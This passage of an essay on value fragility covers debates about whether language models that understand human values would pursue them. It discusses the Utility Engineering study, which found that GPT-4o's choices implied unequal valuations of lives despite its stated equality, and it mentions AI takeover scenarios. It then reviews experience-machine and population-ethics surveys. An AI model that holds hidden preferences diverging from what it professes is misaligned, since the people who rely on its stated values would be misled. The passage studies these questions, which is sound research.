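Language models revived the dispute. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. Since anyone could ask it to judge an outcome, he argued, humanity seemed close to having a usable description of its values, long before machines became powerful enough to take over. He thought this should make people more optimistic than they were when Yudkowsky and his colleagues argued that such a description would be hard to obtain.

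Yudkowsky replied, much as he had to Hibbard, that a machine could understand human values without pursuing them. He had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand them, and thought the hard part was getting those values into its preferences.

Barnett accepted this distinction and said that his argument did not depend on denying it. He argued that if a model can judge outcomes reliably, developers can use its judgements as the aim of another system. That seems right, and it makes the old picture of programmers listing values by hand seem less relevant. But the judgements would then have to remain reliable when a system searches for outcomes that exploit their mistakes, and the imitation scores did not. Sensible answers about ordinary cases are weak evidence that the judgements would remain reliable under such a search.

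Researchers have since tried to find out what models prefer as well as what they know. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Larger models chose more consistently, so a single function described their choices better. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others, although it would presumably say, if asked, that all lives matter equally.

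If those numbers describe what a model would pursue, they are a good example of the gap between knowing what people value and wanting it, but critics doubted that they do. A model forced to choose between two options will pick one even if it is indifferent, and its choice may depend on the wording or order of the options. Adding up many such choices can make a slight habit look like a strong preference. The numbers were also fitted to answers about imaginary outcomes, and those answers may differ from what a model does when it can act. The experiment gives some reason to think that models' preferences differ from those that people endorse, but it doesn't measure how bad a world built on the models' preferences would be.

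### Humans as one another's paperclip maximisers

The general argument for fragility may prove too much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines it in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, an essay on how much control to seek over the future. On this argument, the limited range of outcomes people usually encounter may rank similarly under two slightly different goals, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger range, where the rankings may diverge. The best outcome under one goal could then be no better than a random outcome under the other. Writers on AI call this *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

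The argument applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with experience machines. If they would still think so after reflection, they are effectively paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Even two hedonists might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would fill the universe with a kind of hedonium the other considered nearly worthless. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after they have read a book or fallen in love.

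Carlsmith quotes an analogy from Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then go to opposite ends of the region. Under nearly every theory, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism implies that we should cover the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality implies that we should spend all our time singing praises in giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

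One way to avoid the bleak conclusion is to suppose that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough, as supporters of coherent extrapolated volition hope. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is to suppose that people's selfish wishes would eventually be fully satisfied, leaving the remaining resources for more generous aims. He notes that if this solves the problem for humans, designers might also be able to give AI systems wishes that can be fully satisfied. For example, an agent that wants at least one paperclip has a goal much like a paperclip maximiser's, but a single paperclip satisfies it, so it can leave the rest of the universe alone.

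Carlsmith thinks that many humans would create a future far better than paperclips. If he is right, the general argument contains a mistake, and it might fail for some AI systems too. But humans have similar bodies and brains and grow up among other people, so their values could be close enough to one another to avoid the problem even if an AI's values were not close enough to theirs.

He also suggests that much of the danger depends on assuming that one agent controls everything. People with different values live together fairly well because none of them can impose their perfect world on the others. A reader of his essay added that if agents with different values were always a threat, people should regret ordinary population growth, since every newcomer reduces everyone else's share of power. Few people would prefer an Earth with a tenth of its present population for that reason.

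A balance of power among AI systems would not be enough. If one wanted paperclips, another staples and another drawing pins, they might bargain peacefully and leave nothing for humans. Carlsmith concludes that somebody who cares about good things needs enough power to protect them, but does not need to be a dictator.

### Good futures that fall far short

Value might also be fragile in futures that nobody would call a disaster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that most futures that look very good to us may achieve only a small part of the value that is possible. For example, a rich and peaceful society could be wrong about which digital minds are conscious, what makes a life go well, or whether it is good to create more happy people. Any of these mistakes could eliminate most of the value its future might have had.

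One reason for this is that value may depend on several things multiplied together. Suppose a future gets ten such things 80% right. If they multiply, its share of the possible value is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so it loses almost nine-tenths. If they add up with equal weights, it keeps 80%. Consciousness plausibly multiplies, since nothing else seems to matter much without it, but it is less obvious that music or adventure does.

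Complexity may make value expensive as well as hard to specify. If a good life needs true beliefs, real relationships and variety, it will use far more resources than a mind that only feels pleasure. Intense suffering, by contrast, seems to need very little besides a mind that can suffer. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that humans yield 0.1 units of well-being per unit of resource, and that a simple mind in pain yields −1. A future that spends 90% of its resources on humans and 10% on suffering minds has an average of

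0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01

per unit, so it is slightly worse than nothing. In that case most futures might be bad unless people took great care to prevent suffering, even if they devoted nearly everything to good lives. The calculation depends on the 10%, however, and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. It would have to be a side effect of something else, as it is on farms today.

For a hedonist, an aim that keeps humans is the slightly wrong one. On the earlier figures for humans and simple minds, a flourishing human civilisation that used everything for itself would achieve only a tenth of the value a hedonist thinks possible.

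## What people judge when asked about such cases

A hedonist can conclude from the replacement argument that happier minds should replace humans. Critics argue that replacement would be terrible, so a theory that implies we should do it must be false. Philosophers call this a *reductio*, and it is only as strong as the judgement that replacement would be terrible. Much of the relevant research tests related judgements, such as whether people would give up real life for pleasure and whether they think extra happy people make the world better.

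### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, used an imagined tank to ask what matters to people besides how their experiences feel "from the inside". A later version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, removes some reasons for refusing to plug in. Users stay for life and forget that they plugged in, so nothing spoils the pleasure. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

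Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 version of the thought experiment to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. A majority preference does not prove that contact with reality is good for people. Most people also want to be rich, but someone who doesn't care about money is not making a mistake. The argument against hedonism works better as an inference from the preference to its best explanation, that real lives are better for people. It then fails if something else explains the preference better.

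Some refusals have other explanations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused had ignored part of the description, for instance by worrying that the machine might not work. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. Neither reason is evidence about whether life in the machine would be good for the person living it.

### Waking up in the machine

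People might also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have. To test this, de Brigard (2010) reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, students with no background in philosophy imagined a man at the door telling them that their whole life so far had been a computer program. They could stay in the machine or return to reality. 54% chose to return when the man told them nothing about their real life, 13% when it was life in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

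De Brigard attributes these results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. This bias would explain why people living in reality refuse the machine and why many people who think they are in the machine refuse reality. The prison version is weak evidence for this, since someone can value reality and still not want to live in a cell. The Monaco version is better evidence because leaving offered a life that was both real and luxurious, yet half the students stayed.

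The experiment had only 24 students for each version, so a single student could change a result by four percentage points. De Brigard also asked none of his groups Nozick's original question. And leaving the machine means losing everyone one has ever known, even if one's new home is in Monaco. The philosopher Basil Smith therefore replied that staying may be a rational wish to hold on to people and places rather than a bias (reported in Weijers 2019, *There's No Place Like Home*).

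Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and will forget having chosen. Students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on his family and society. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original scenario.

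Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks this difference of about 40 percentage points into three parts. Rewriting the scenario to reduce irrelevant worries added 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. So status quo bias seems to explain some of the refusals, but perhaps less than half.

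Even without the bias, the slight majority who favoured the machine may still value reality. Boris would have far more pleasure in the machine, and someone who values both pleasure and reality could think the extra pleasure makes up for losing reality. Rowland (2017) therefore rewrote the case in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* so that both lives were equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life.

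The survey had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good. Rowland answers that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference. But even a person who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose reality if they lose no pleasure by it, in case hedonism is false. The result suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

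Hindriks and Douven offered people a pill that makes life feel much better without changing their perception of the world, and 53% accepted it, compared with 29% for the experience machine. Some of the increase may be because pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes. But people who care about contact with reality also have less reason to refuse the pill, so the result fits Nozick's explanation as well as it fits the view that strange technology puts people off.

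People seem to care more about other people than about reality itself. When Weijers put a cleaned-up version of Nozick's question to 140 American adults, 42% thought they should accept a place in the machine. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines and would never be in contact again. Of these, 68% would accept, though the machine could offer only simulated versions of the people they had lost. If people refuse the machine mainly to stay with the people they love, their refusals support a preference-affecting view at least as well as the view that reality is good in itself. Killing and replacing humans would also destroy their attachments to the people they love.

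In the experiment closest to the replacement argument, Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides constant pure pleasure, like a heroin high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% said this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that asking about everyone may bring in moral judgements, whereas hedonism is a theory of what is good for each person. That is a fair objection to using the result against hedonism, but the replacement argument is about which outcome is better overall, so moral judgements are relevant to it. A more serious problem is that people may have pictured boredom or addiction, which pure pleasure would not include. The question was also about existing beings, not new ones created because they are easy to please.

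### Adding happy people

Replacement can be an improvement only if creating satisfied minds makes the world better. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022, *Population ethical intuitions*) tested whether people think it does. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, at 0 on a scale from −100 to +100. They then rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, on a seven-point scale where 4 means "equally good" and higher ratings mean better. The average rating was 5.06 for adding a person at +100 and 3.08 for adding a person at −100.

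These participants thought that adding a happy person was good, and about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad, so they did not share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. In an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, nearly 75% of participants thought that a couple deciding whether to have a child should consider both the happiness and the suffering the child might experience. Only 15% thought the couple should consider just the suffering. Defenders of a preference-affecting view therefore can't claim that it simply describes what ordinary people think about new lives.

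But participants may also have considered how the new person would affect others. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *The psychology of population ethics* finds it very hard to get people to ignore effects on parents and society. The wording may matter too. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, much closer to neutral.

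People treated happiness and suffering less symmetrically when judging whole populations. Caviola and colleagues asked 474 Americans how much happiness a world would need to be better than no world at all. One group imagined 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. The other group imagined a world where everyone had both feelings at different times. On average, the first group said about 75% of the people would need to be happy, and the second said everyone would need to be happy about 75% of the time. Torture may be more intense than love, so in another experiment the researchers used mild feelings and told participants that the good and bad ones were equally strong. Both averages fell to just over 60%, and the most common answer was 51%.

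The threshold may be much higher when people imagine creating the world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding that people would need about 100 happy lives for every unhappy one before they pushed a button to create a new world. The Center campaigns against suffering, so it has a reason to stress this figure, but it is plausible that people set a higher threshold for creating a world than for judging one. This difference would also affect judgements about replacing humans, because someone would have to carry out the replacement.

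Caviola and colleagues found that people value both higher total and higher average wellbeing in a population. Because they cared about the average, participants even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered less than those already there. Few people would defend that preference as a principle. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, the preference for the better total grew stronger.

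Reflection moved participants towards total utilitarianism, which a total utilitarian might take as support for the theory. But the scenarios included only human lives and described only how happy they were. Caviola and colleagues note that many people probably also value knowledge, beauty and complexity. Someone can agree that one more happy person improves the world and still prefer a thousand humans to a million simple minds with more happiness in total.

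### Losing humanity

Judgements about extinction might show whether people object to the killing or to the absence of humans afterwards. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of the 183 American participants said that human extinction would be bad. To find out why, the researchers used a comparison from Parfit between no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked these outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the latter judged losing the last fifth of humanity to be worse than losing the first four-fifths, presumably because humanity could not recover.

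The table shows the share of participants who chose the second difference. The samples included 1,251 British and 855 American participants, each of whom saw one version.

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
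| It kills people, and any survivors eventually have a very long, wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Most people responded first to the deaths. In Torres's terms, they began with something like an equivalence view and moved towards a further-loss view once they thought about the future. The infertility version, which is closest to the peaceful replacement that a ban on killing would still allow, made a clear difference in Britain, but the increase in the American sample was not statistically significant.

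None of these versions included successors, so they do not show whether people would think happy digital minds made up for the loss. In the last version, survivors would be very happy, and extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. People who wanted to save the happiness might accept even happier successors, but hedonium would not satisfy those who wanted to save the culture.

### Bias or evidence

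One can use findings like these to debunk a judgement, just as some people use the evolutionary origins of values to cast doubt on them. The judgement against replacement is an obvious target because humans make it, in a world that humans control. Status quo bias and favouritism towards our own species could each contribute to it. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, consider whether findings about the origins of people's views on the moral status of animals might debunk those views.

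People are also bad at responding to large numbers. In a study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. This supports Tännsjö's warning about judging vast populations by intuition, though it does not apply to Knutsson's cases with modest numbers.

A reversal like de Brigard's could test whether objections to replacing humans reflect status quo bias. Suppose simple, contented minds already fill the galaxy, and someone proposes replacing them with humans who would have less well-being in total. A person who objects to this as strongly as to replacing humans may be defending whoever is already there. Now suppose the galaxy is empty and someone must choose which population to create. A person who still chooses humans is not favouring the status quo, though they may be acting out of loyalty to their species.

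A successful debunking argument would remove an objection to maximising pleasure, but it would give no reason to think that pleasure is all that matters. About 45% of Weijers's students still chose reality for Boris after Weijers had tried to remove the biases.

Alternatively, one can treat people's considered judgements as data about what they value. Even a tendency to stay in whatever life one has might show that people care more about continuing their projects and relationships than about reality. An AI trying to learn their values would need to know that.

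In Weijers's experiments, the share of people choosing the experience machine ranged from 16% to 68%, depending on the wording and on who answered. He also found that Americans who had felt depressed in the past week, or who were interested in virtual reality, were more likely to accept it, although he did not correct for the number of factors he examined. So there may be no single human judgement about the machine for an AI to learn. People seem more consistent in preferring reality when pleasure is equal, but this doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

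On a realist view of ethics, even stable and nearly unanimous judgements can be wrong. Philosophers may not judge much better than other people. When Guido Löhr gave them several versions of the experience machine, their answers were only slightly more consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most people may one day prefer the machine, as virtual reality becomes more familiar. A realist would have to say that this change in human values had either corrected a mistake or introduced one, and a survey could not settle which.
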